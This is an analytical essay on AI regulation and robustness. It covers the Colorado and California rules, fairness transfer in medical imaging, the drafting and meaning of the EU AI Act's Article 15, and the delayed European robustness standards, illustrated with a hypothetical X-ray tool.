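Colorado went further than New York with its 2024 AI Act, which covered "high-risk" AI systems and created an affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The act never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law drops that duty. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored the replacement, told CBS News (2026) that the earlier law was "pretty aggressive".

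The new law focuses on procedure. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), it applies to tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Organisations must tell people that they use such a tool. After an unfavourable decision, people can correct false personal data and ask for a human to reconsider. Developers must give customers technical documentation covering the tool's intended uses and known limitations, and must notify them of material changes. A conscientious developer could use this documentation to warn that a tool performs badly in some conditions, but the summary mentions no duty to test for such limitations.

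Enforcement will probably be gentle at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. EPIC objects that many organisations likely to use these tools are exempt and that individuals cannot sue over violations of their new rights, although existing discrimination law still applies. The attorney general's department published draft rules in October 2026 and said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the department has not defined this promise and is not bound by it, and asks for at least twelve months to comply.

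In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could still delay the start date. The date had not changed by 20 November, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026).

California rules that start on the same day connect fairness with performance more directly. As Zweifel-Keegan describes them, businesses must generally offer people an alternative to fully automated decisions or an appeal to a human. A business that uses a tool solely to assess applicants' ability can avoid this requirement only if the tool both works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

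### Does fairness depend on robustness?

Fairness depends on robustness because a fairness audit protects people only if its result holds in the conditions where they encounter the system. The lending model that became unfair within months is one example where the result did not hold.

Local Law 144 shows how easily an audit result can fail to apply to a particular employer. The law allows audits to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they set different cut-off scores. For example, the tool might advance 60% of men and 48% of women in the pooled data, a ratio of 0.80. With the same software and scores, an employer with a stricter cut-off might advance 20% of men and 12% of women, a ratio of 0.60. Gerchick and colleagues found that readers often could not tell how much of an employer's own data had gone into the audit on its website.

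*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff et al., 2022) examined this problem between sites in two applications, one using images of skin conditions and the other using electronic health records. It showed that a model that is fair in the setting where it was trained may not be fair in another. It also found that real shifts can be more complicated than much of the technical literature assumes, because several types can occur at once, so a remedy designed for one type may not restore fairness.

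Newer work suggests that making a model fairer at its original site may not make it fairer elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested models on six collections of chest X-rays from around the world, as well as on images of skin and eyes. Many models used demographic shortcuts, relying on signs of characteristics such as age or race in an image to predict disease. Correcting for these shortcuts reduced the differences between groups on the original data, but the models with the best balance of accuracy and fairness there were often not the best in new settings. Models whose internal representations contained less demographic information tended to be fairer in those settings.

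These studies show that fairness can fail to transfer to new settings, at least in medical imaging and health records. They do not show how often this happens in systems that hospitals have bought, or whether hiring and lending tools fail in the same way. They also do not show that robustness is more important than fairness, since a robust tool can be consistently unfair.

Critics of a general emphasis on robustness can also point out that stable average performance may hide worse performance for some groups. Suppose the X-ray tool flags 90% of pneumonia cases in every patient group at the original hospitals. At a new hospital, it flags 94% of cases in one group, which accounts for four-fifths of all pneumonia cases there, but only 74% of cases among other patients. Its overall sensitivity is still 90%, so a test of the average would find no loss of robustness, even though the tool is now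 more than four times as likely to miss pneumonia in those other patients as in the larger group.

A method for improving robustness can benefit some categories much more than others. Xu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, studied adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately altered images so that it learns to resist attack. One such model recognised 93% of ordinary pictures of cars but only 65% of ordinary pictures of cats. Under attack, the figures were 67% and 17%. The training data contained equal numbers of each, and conventional training on the same data did not produce this disparity on ordinary pictures. Cars and cats are not social groups, so the experiment does not demonstrate discrimination.

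A fairness audit at the original three hospitals would have found no gap in the X-ray tool's sensitivity. A pass mark for worst-group performance would therefore have to cover each patient group at each new hospital.

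## What the laws say about robustness

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act could provide the legal basis for such a pass mark, because it makes robustness a condition for selling high-risk systems. But it contains no figures, and its main phrases come from different stages of drafting. The company selling the X-ray tool would have to use those phrases to work out how much sensitivity the tool is allowed to lose at a new hospital.

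### How resistance to attack became a separate requirement

In April 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission, the EU's executive, published the ethics guidelines on which the AI Act draws. The guidelines' principle of "technical robustness and safety" included resilience to attacks. The OECD adopted its own principles a month later, and the accompanying explanation counts digital security risks among the adverse conditions that a robust system can withstand. The Commission's 2020 White Paper, a consultation document on regulating AI, likewise included resilience to attacks under "robustness and accuracy".

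Nolte and colleagues trace the change to the Commission's draft AI Act of 2021, the first official document to treat accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as three separate requirements. The Commission put resilience against attacks under cybersecurity, and lawmakers kept that division. Recital 27, one of the Act's non-binding explanatory paragraphs, keeps part of the older meaning by including resistance to attempts to alter a system's use or performance in "technical robustness".

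An amendment that the European Parliament proposed in June 2023 supports this account. It would have made the robustness paragraph of the 2021 draft cover malicious manipulation of the inputs a system learns from (EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, shows both texts). The final paragraph omits this, and the law covers manipulated training data under cybersecurity instead.

| Subject | Commission draft, 2021 | Parliament's amendments, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
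|---|---|---|---|
| Overall level | "Appropriate", in light of the intended purpose | The same, plus state-of-the-art measures | "Appropriate" |
| Errors and faults | "Resilient" | Measures to make systems "as resilient as possible" | "As resilient as possible", plus measures |
| Systems that keep learning | Mitigate feedback loops | Also address malicious inputs | Reduce the risk of feedback loops as far as possible, and mitigate them |
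| Measurement | No provision | The AI Office convenes measurement bodies and gives non-binding guidance | The Commission encourages benchmarks and methods |

The division is awkward to apply because an accident and an attack can cause the same failure. A bright patch on an X-ray might come from a faulty detector or from someone altering the file, and a diagnostic tool could miss pneumonia in either case. Only the faulty detector would raise a robustness problem under Article 15.

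Nolte and colleagues also find a conflict with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which defines cybersecurity to include accidental threats as well as deliberate ones. The AI Act lets providers use a certificate issued under the Cybersecurity Act to show that they meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The certificate might therefore cover some accidental failures without counting towards the robustness requirements.

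### How much robustness Article 15 requires

Paragraph 1 of the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 2 concerns methods of measurement. Paragraph 3 covers the accuracy figures that providers (the companies responsible for putting systems on the market) must declare. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in a system or its environment, and paragraph 5 covers attacks.

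Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", which sounds much stricter than the "appropriate" level in paragraph 1. Nolte and colleagues reconcile the two by treating paragraph 1 as a general principle and paragraph 4 as its more specific application. On their reading, the appropriate level of robustness is the highest one possible, but the provider must also take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, balance robustness against the Act's other requirements, and keep the remaining risk acceptable.

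The drafting history suggests that the mismatch may simply result from negotiation. The Commission wrote "appropriate" in 2021, and Parliament proposed "as possible" in 2023 without changing the earlier word. A court would still have to interpret the text as it stands, and the reading Nolte and colleagues propose gives both phrases a role.

However, a duty to maximise robustness could make a system worse if taken literally. Suppose that retraining the X-ray tool raises its sensitivity on an unfamiliar scanner from 84% to 88%, but lowers it on the usual scanners from 93% to 89%. The gap shrinks from nine points to one, so the tool is more stable, but it misses more pneumonia overall if most patients are X-rayed on the usual scanners.

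The drafters anticipated such conflicts. In an explanatory note to a January 2022 draft (reproduced in Better Regulation, 2022), they explain that they changed Article 9, on risk management, because some requirements could conflict. Their first example is a conflict between accuracy and robustness. The final Article 9 requires providers to strike "an appropriate balance" in meeting the requirements, and providers must record any trade-offs in their technical documentation. The duty to be "as resilient as possible" therefore cannot mean maximizing robustness regardless of the other requirements.

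Article 9 could also make the level more concrete. In the version on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the risk that remains after a provider's safety measures must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. Providers must also eliminate or reduce the risks they identify through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". Together, these duties set a minimum level and require providers to improve on it where possible.

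Suppose that missing more than 10% of pneumonia cases at any hospital is an unacceptable risk. A tool that catches only 80% of cases on one hospital's scanner would then fail, even if nobody knew how to build a better one. A tool that catches 91% would meet the minimum, but its provider would still have to adopt a known fix that raised the figure to 94% without doing harm elsewhere. This reading explains why the Act needs both phrases, and under it the best available performance isn't automatically good enough.

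Article 9 leaves open how much a provider must spend on such a fix. British safety law uses the principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company may stop once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A court could read Article 9 similarly, but the text refers to technical feasibility, not cost.

Article 9 also does not specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable. In practice the provider judges first, because it runs the risk management system, and an authority may disagree later. The provider must also test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The Act therefore requires a pass mark, but the provider chooses it. The X-ray company could choose 90% or 75% if it did so before testing and could defend the choice.

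### What providers must measure

Under paragraph 3, the instructions for use must state a system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 13 requires them to also state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. A hospital that buys the X-ray tool should therefore find its level of robustness in the instructions. But the Act does not define accuracy or explain its role in measuring robustness.

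Nolte and colleagues interpret accuracy as good performance in general, which providers may measure with whatever metric suits the system. This makes sense for the X-ray tool, since the share of correct answers would reveal little about how often it misses pneumonia. But this flexibility also lets providers choose a metric that makes their system look good. Researchers commonly measure robustness by comparing accuracy before and after a change, so the choice of accuracy metric can determine whether a system appears robust.

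For example, suppose that each of two scanners produces images of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have pneumonia:

| | Usual scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia cases flagged | 46 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Other patients wrongly flagged | 95 of 950 | 76 of 950 |
| Share of all answers correct | 90.1% | 90.9% |

On the new scanner, the share of correct answers rises slightly even though the tool misses 15 cases instead of 4. Nolte and colleagues call for research into this kind of "robustness hacking", which they compare to choosing favourable fairness metrics. The Act may already contain part of the remedy. Nolte and colleagues infer from its documentation rules that providers should measure accuracy both overall and separately for each group on which they intend the system to be used. That would help to reveal weak performance in one group, but would not stop a provider from using the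 wrong metric for every group.

Paragraph 2 could narrow the provider's choice, but it only requires the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Harmonised standards may eventually provide more detail.

Another difficulty is that the Act regulates whole systems, while researchers study models. Besides its model, the X-ray system includes software that loads and resizes the image, a rule that converts the model's score into a flag, and a display for the radiologist. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must assess each component individually and derive the system's overall performance from the results. They base this on paragraph 5, which lists training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model itself as possible points of attack, and on paragraph 4, which allows backup and fail-safe plans.

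Assessing components helps locate a fault, but it is a weak substitute for testing the whole system. If three components each handle 98% of images correctly after a scanner change, and their errors are independent, the system handles about 94% correctly (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98). If all three fail on the same images, the figure is 98%. A fragile model may also be part of a robust system if another component detects unusual images and sends them straight to a radiologist. Nolte and colleagues recognise that components can depend on one another, and paragraph 1 applies to the system, so a provider would also need an end-to-end test.

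### Consistent performance and feedback loops

Article 15 requires systems to perform "consistently", again without a definition. Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance over time, meaning results that stay close to their average, could count as consistency. They acknowledge that some variation is unavoidable and that the acceptable amount depends on context.

Variance alone would be a poor test because a consistently bad tool would pass it. Variance also ignores the order of the results. Quarterly figures of 96%, 94%, 92% and 90% have the same variance as 92%, 96%, 90% and 94%, although only the first sequence shows a steady decline. A consistency requirement would therefore need a minimum level for each period and a check for trends.

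It is also unclear what period the requirement covers. Article 15 uses "lifecycle", whereas Article 12, on record-keeping, uses "lifetime". Nolte and colleagues consider whether "lifetime" means only the years in operation and "lifecycle" everything from design to retirement. The broader meaning is puzzling because the Act generally exempts systems from its requirements during development, except for tests in real-world conditions. The researchers suggest lawmakers may have wanted developers to consider robustness during design as well as check it before deployment.

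The drafts weaken any argument that relies on the difference between "lifecycle" and "lifetime". In 2021 the Commission used "lifecycle" in both Articles, and Parliament later proposed "lifetime" for record-keeping while leaving "lifecycle" in Article 15. A court can learn little from that change about the period Article 15 covers. Importantly for a hospital, either word includes the years after purchase, when scanners and patients are most likely to change.

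Paragraph 4 also covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its future inputs. If the X-ray tool kept learning from cases that radiologists had confirmed, and they examined flagged images more carefully than others, the new training data would underrepresent the kinds of pneumonia the tool already missed. The tool could then become worse at finding them. Providers of systems that keep learning after sale must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible.

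The paragraph does not mention feedback loops in systems that stay fixed after sale, although a film recommender can change its users' tastes even without retraining. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers of fixed systems may have to address such loops under paragraph 1, because the loops can reduce accuracy. This reading is reasonable, since a duty of consistent performance would otherwise have a large gap. But paragraph 1 requires only an appropriate level of accuracy, so the duty for fixed systems may be weaker.

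Nolte and colleagues add that researchers usually study biased feedback loops as a fairness problem. The Act's robustness paragraph therefore includes a fairness duty, although robustness and fairness have traditionally been separate research fields.

### Attacks and routes to compliance

Paragraph 5 requires systems to be "resilient" against unauthorised attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. It lists more specific threats than paragraph 4, including deliberately misleading inputs and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. The list ends with "model flaws", a term that Nolte and colleagues find vague and without an established technical meaning.

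They infer from the absence of "as possible" that the standard for attacks is slightly lower than the standard for accidents. They explain the difference by saying that providers can mostly control accidental causes, whereas attackers adapt to each new defence. The wording does differ, but this explanation fits a software bug better than a distribution shift, where the cause lies outside the system. The X-ray company cannot choose which scanners fifty hospitals buy or which patients arrive, but it can control who has access to its training data.

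Providers also have more ways to show compliance with the cybersecurity requirements than with the robustness requirements. Besides the certificates under the Cybersecurity Act, they can rely on the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products. A high-risk system that falls under that law and meets its conditions counts as complying with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The X-ray company could not use this option because the law doesn't cover medical devices. No comparable law gives providers this option for robustness.

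### Deadlines, machinery and fines

No provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. The EU's first substantive amendment of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Lawmakers said they postponed the high-risk requirements partly because technical standards were late.

The *Article 15* page from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, gives the new dates. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The X-ray tool is a medical device, so the later date would normally apply. But Annex III also includes emergency patient triage systems, so the company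 would need to check whether the earlier date applied.

Many older systems will be exempt from the requirements. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers systems already on the market only if their designs change significantly after the relevant date, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This is an odd result for robustness, because a system's performance can fall without any change to its design. If a private hospital bought the X-ray tool in 2027 and replaced its scanner in 2029, the tool could become less accurate, but Article 15 would not apply.

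The amendment also changed how the requirements apply to machinery. Previously, they would have applied directly to, say, a high-risk system that stops a factory robot when a person comes too close. Now the Commission must add requirements for such systems to the EU's Machinery Regulation, with effect by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act, including Article 15, and provide a consistent level of protection. Machinery makers may therefore face equivalent duties, but how much robustness they must show will depend on the Commission's wording. Cars and aircraft already had a similar arrangement.

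Article 15 still applies directly to medical devices and some other products, but the Commission may limit it where the product's own safety law gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those limits, which must not reduce the overall level of protection.

myctrl.tools' *Art. 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a compliance guide, gives the maximum fine for breaching the Article as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For large companies the higher figure applies, so one with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies it is the lower figure. The 2026 amendment extends this treatment to "small mid-cap" companies, the next size up. If one of these had a turnover of €100 million, its maximum fine would fall from €15 million to €3 million.

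These sums are large enough to matter, but an authority would first have to show a breach. That could be difficult if the provider had chosen a low threshold and documented its reasons. The clearest violations would probably be procedural, such as failing to set a threshold before testing or omitting the robustness level from the instructions.

### Robustness in other frameworks

The US risk framework from NIST defines robustness more clearly than the AI Act does, but companies don't have to follow it. Under the framework, robustness is a system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". A robust system should also limit harm to people even in an unexpected setting. For the X-ray tool, that could mean declining to assess an image from an unknown scanner and leaving it in the ordinary queue. Like the EU, NIST deals with attacks mainly under security.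 The framework does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate, so each organisation decides for itself how robust a system must be.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It binds the states that ratify it, but the duty in Article 12 is loose. States must take, "as appropriate", measures to promote the reliability of AI systems and trust in their outputs, which could include requirements for adequate quality and security. The word "robustness" does not appear in the Article. A state could comply by adopting a rule like Article 15 of the EU AI Act, or perhaps by encouraging voluntary standards.

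South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, directly binds companies. To make their systems safe and reliable, operators of "high-impact" AI must manage risks, protect users and arrange human oversight. The Act itself does not set a minimum level of performance under changed conditions.

Chinese officials have been more willing to use numbers. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document issued by China's cybersecurity standards committee in 2024, sets pass marks for chatbots and similar services. In a sample of at least 1,000 test questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of the questions in a set it should not answer, and no more than 5% of the questions in a set it should answer.

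These figures show that an authority can specify a sample, a metric and a threshold, and can guard against a service that passes by refusing everything. However, they concern prohibited content more than robustness. Unless the test includes rephrased questions, a chatbot could pass it and still fail when users word the same questions differently.

### General-purpose models

The gap is wider for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models that pose "systemic risk" to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Nolte and colleagues find no equivalent requirement for robustness, even though research shows that distribution shifts affect language models too. The Act requires neither cybersecurity nor robustness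 for less powerful general-purpose models.

The Act does not explain the omission. Nolte and colleagues suggest that it may result from complicated political negotiations, since the Commission's first draft did not cover these models. The omission also has a practical justification, because a developer cannot easily set one acceptable error rate for a model that customers may use to write poems, summarise contracts or sort medical records.

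Article 15 fills part of the gap when a company builds a general-purpose model into a high-risk system. If the X-ray company used one to draft its tool's reports, the whole tool would have to be robust. The company might struggle to show this without information from the model's developer. Under the 2026 amendment, the company and the developer must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply. They could include the model's results on unfamiliar data, but the Act does not specifically require them to.

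The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the Act. In its chapter on safety and security, signatories commit to safety measures that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. The commitment applies to safeguards against severe risks, and the Code does not set a success rate for them. A developer could comply even if its model became much less accurate on, say, medical notes in an unfamiliar format.

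American state laws on the most powerful models have a similar focus. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause mass casualties. They must also report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, requires incident reports within 72 hours and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

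Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

None of these duties requires a minimum level of robustness. A developer could choose to set one in its safety framework, and an auditor could then compare the model's results with it. If the framework set no minimum, an auditor who checked the developer only against that framework would have no basis for failing a model that performed badly in new conditions.

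## The attempt to write a European robustness standard

The EU left standards bodies to supply the detail missing from Article 15. In May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal, the European Commission sent a request for standards, M/593, to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that bring together Europe's national standards bodies. A harmonised standard on robustness would give the company selling the X-ray tool a presumption of compliance. By early December 2026 CEN and CENELEC had not published one. They had moved robustness to a new draft number, and the public registers gave no date for it.

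### What the Commission asked for

M/593 treats accuracy and robustness as separate items. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts to help with drafting, lists them as items 6 and 7, after record-keeping, transparency and human oversight.

According to Tamponi and colleagues, the Commission wanted concrete, verifiable specifications that reflect the state of the art and include testing procedures. Where a standard could not cover every use of AI, it had to offer at least a range of technical options, with guidance on applying them. This is more than Article 15 provides, but a standard could meet the request without setting a passing threshold. For example, it could describe three ways to test an X-ray tool on unfamiliar scanners, explain when each is suitable, and still let the company choose the threshold.

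The drafters also started before the law was finished. The original request referred to the proposal for the Act, as the European Commission noted when renewing it. Parliament's amendment containing the phrase "as resilient as possible" came a month after CEN and CENELEC accepted the work.

Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, had until 30 April 2025 to deliver. That month, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which Europe's trade union confederation helps to produce for the committee, warned of delays and expected drafts to reach public consultation over the summer. A timeline from the Council of the EU shows a new request in 2025 with a deadline of August 2026, the month the high-risk requirements were then due to apply. The timeline projected delivery in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. Even on this official forecast, companies would have had little or no time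 to use the standards before the requirements applied.

### What happened to the robustness draft

Robustness was at first one subject in a single "AI trustworthiness framework". In late 2024 the committee invited national experts to comment on a working draft, which StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* describes as "high-level horizontal requirements", meaning they apply across all sectors. The committee later split the framework into Part 1, on logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2, on accuracy and robustness. Part 2 is numbered prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard).

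ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), an entry in Serbia's standards register, lists 6 January 2026 as the deadline for comments on Part 2. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the working group discussed the last requests for reconsideration on 28 and 30 January. The group was then due to send its final version to the Commission, which reviews drafts before national standards bodies comment and vote on them in a public enquiry.

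By July the numbering had changed. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists logging, transparency and human oversight as separate parts, with transparency numbered 18229-2. It doesn't mention a draft on accuracy and robustness, but it names only about half of the committee's 35 projects.

Germany's standards body, DIN, now lists accuracy and robustness as separate parts of its *AI trustworthiness framework*. Accuracy is Part 4, and robustness is Part 5, with the planned number DIN EN 18229-5. Both entries give 4 August 2026 as the project's start date, but neither gives a stage or an expected date. DIN's entry for the old number can mislead because it keeps the title "Accuracy and robustness" above an abstract about transparency. The draft date in that entry, January 2027, therefore appears to apply to transparency. Spain's AI agency, AESIA,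 also refers readers of its robustness guide to the old number.

Several related drafts had progressed further. The drafts on cybersecurity and logging entered public enquiry in May 2026, according to their entries in iTeh Standards' online catalogue, *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* lists the enquiry on risk management as closing at the end of July, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists the one on human oversight as closing on 7 October.

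| Subject | Number | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Entered public enquiry, 7 May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Entered public enquiry, 28 May 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public enquiry open until the end of July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Public enquiry open until 7 October 2026 |
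| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | German project began, 4 August 2026 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | German project began, 4 August 2026 |

The record doesn't show that the experts failed to agree on robustness. The working group had a final version by early February. The split also affected Part 1, and a new number doesn't necessarily mean a new text. The setback came between February and August, during or after the planned review by the Commission. The Commission may have found the draft too vague to support the law, or the reasons may have been administrative. Outsiders cannot tell, because CEN and CENELEC keep ongoing projects confidential.

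In February 2026 the robustness draft was ahead of the draft on bias, prEN 18283. The committee was still adjusting the bias draft and aimed to send it to the Commission by 15 June, about four months after the planned date for the robustness draft. The record therefore also gives little support to the idea that European standards writers put fairness first.

Little time is left to finish a robustness standard before Article 15 first applies in December 2027. EN 18286 took about a year to get from the start of its public enquiry to the Official Journal. At that pace, a robustness standard would have to enter public enquiry by about the end of 2026. Companies can show compliance without a harmonised standard, but they would have to justify their tests and pass marks themselves.

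### Are process rules easier to agree on?

EN 18286 sets out how providers should run a quality-management system. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, adamleonsmith lists documentation procedures, resource management and a framework that assigns responsibilities to managers and staff. The X-ray company might comply by naming the person who reviews performance at new hospitals and keeping a record of each review. It could do both without knowing how much sensitivity the tool may lose on a new scanner.

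The Commission announced the standard's citation on 19 October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. The first standard to arrive was a process standard, which fits the view that process rules are easier to agree on. People who disagree about the right pass mark can still agree that a company should write one down. Process rules also suit a law that covers both exam grading and X-ray triage, because every provider has staff and documents, but few have systems that make the same kind of error.

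But EN 18286 also met resistance. In the public enquiry that closed in January 2026, it failed to win enough support both by number of countries and by population. It drew 1,288 comments, and the committee set aside five days in London to discuss requests for reconsideration before the standard went to a formal vote. Other process standards were also late. The draft on logging, a highly procedural requirement, entered public enquiry three weeks after the more technical draft on cybersecurity. One standard finishing early when so many others were late is weak evidence about process rules in general.

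The committee has also made progress on some standards for measuring performance. ETUC reported in February that a document on evaluating language-processing systems, which covers how to select, implement and interpret metrics, had gained approval with comments. Experts may therefore agree on how to measure a system's performance even when they cannot agree on how well it must perform. A robustness standard of that kind would help the X-ray company produce a credible sensitivity figure for a new scanner, but would not set the minimum figure the scanner must reach.

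### What the international standards cover

The main existing documents on testing robustness are the ISO/IEC 24029 series, from two international standards organisations. They cover neural networks, the type of model behind most image classifiers and chatbots. Part 1 is a technical report that surveys testing methods. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) shows that CEN and CENELEC adopted the report in December 2023. It gives companies useful background but does not create a presumption of compliance.

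Part 1 divides the methods into three groups. *Statistical methods* measure how far performance drops compared with a reference set of unaltered data. Suppose the X-ray tool flags 455 of 500 pneumonia cases on a new scanner. Its measured sensitivity is 91%, but with a sample this size the 95% confidence interval runs from about 88.5% to 93.5%. If the pass mark is 90%, a standard has to specify whether the measured figure or the lower end of the interval must exceed it, because the tool would pass only under the first rule.

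*Formal methods* use mathematical proof to cover every change within a defined set. As a toy example, imagine a model that reads only two brightness values, a and b, and flags an image when

score = 3a − 2b > 0.

For an image with a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the score is 0.8. If each value can move up or down by as much as 0.1, the score can fall by at most 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5, to 0.3. The image therefore keeps its flag under every permitted change, including untested ones. If the values can move by 0.2, the worst score is −0.2 and the guarantee fails. Real networks have far more inputs and many layers of calculation, so proofs are much harder and, as Tamponi and colleagues note, rely on restrictive assumptions. A limit on brightness changes also poorly captures the effect of a new scanner, which may alter contrast, resolution and framing together.

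*Empirical methods* rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. Radiologists might look for a pattern in the cases that the tool missed on images from a portable scanner. They could notice problems that nobody had thought to simulate, but two panels of radiologists might reach different conclusions.

Part 2 covers formal methods. Genorma's catalogue entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, describes it as guidance on how to "select, apply and manage" these methods, and shows the European version at a preliminary stage in January 2023. Tamponi and colleagues found in 2025 that Europe had still not adopted it. Part 3 covers statistical methods. According to the ISO/IEC draft, these allow a wide exploration of a network's possible inputs and can supplement any other assessment. The draft was in its final ballot until 27 April 2026.

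The series covers only neural networks, so it leaves out much of what Article 15 covers. It doesn't apply to a lender's decision tree, which reaches its answer through a sequence of yes-or-no questions, or to the software in the X-ray system that resizes images before they reach the model. Part 1's definition is also a poor basis for a legal test. As Tamponi and colleagues report it, robustness means maintaining performance under *any* circumstances, which no real system can do.

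### One general standard or many specific ones

Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards cannot meet the Commission's request. They expect a standard that has to suit every system to become so abstract that providers make arbitrary choices and comply only superficially. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy draft as "not specific to any particular sector", which gives their concern some support.

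Their main illustration is the pair of studies on kidney cancer and tuberculosis detectors. The kidney cancer researchers trained their model on tissue images from an American archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas, and tested it on images from Aachen in Germany. They ran six attacks at three strengths each and measured how often the attacks succeeded on 450 image tiles. They also tried two ways of training the model to resist attack. The tuberculosis researchers studied a change of population instead of attacks. They compared their model's results on American images with its results on further images from Shenzhen.

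Both teams reported the same main metric, AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A standard that only required "AUROC before and after a change" would fit both studies but reveal little about whether either had tested the right change. It could also miss a practical failure, because if a new scanner lowered every score by the same amount, AUROC would not change, but a tool with a fixed cut-off would flag fewer pneumonia cases.

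The tuberculosis study also shows why a drop in AUROC can be hard to interpret. The Shenzhen images came with confirmed diagnoses, whereas the American collection recorded features associated with tuberculosis and included other lung abnormalities. The drop could therefore reflect differences in patients, equipment or the definition of a positive case. A standard for chest imaging could require consistent diagnoses across both sets, but a standard for all AI systems would probably omit that detail.

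According to Tamponi and colleagues, the 2024 brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls for a small number of general requirements that apply across sectors, with sector-specific additions only when strictly necessary. The general requirements should still be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" to help providers choose tests for a particular use. Tamponi and colleagues consider it hardly feasible for requirements to be both this general and this prescriptive.

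Tamponi and colleagues accept that general standards are more efficient to develop and maintain. A company that sells software to both hospitals and insurers would have only one set of terms and procedures to learn. The committee also missed its deadline for one general robustness standard, so it would struggle to write a separate one for every high-risk use.

The kidney and tuberculosis studies also do not rule out a useful general standard. It could require every provider to name the behaviour that must stay stable, list the changes expected in use, justify any omissions and set a pass mark before testing. Neither research team could then have substituted the other's test without explaining why. But an authority could not use the general standard to decide whether the company's list of scanners was long enough, or whether 90% was acceptable for pneumonia.

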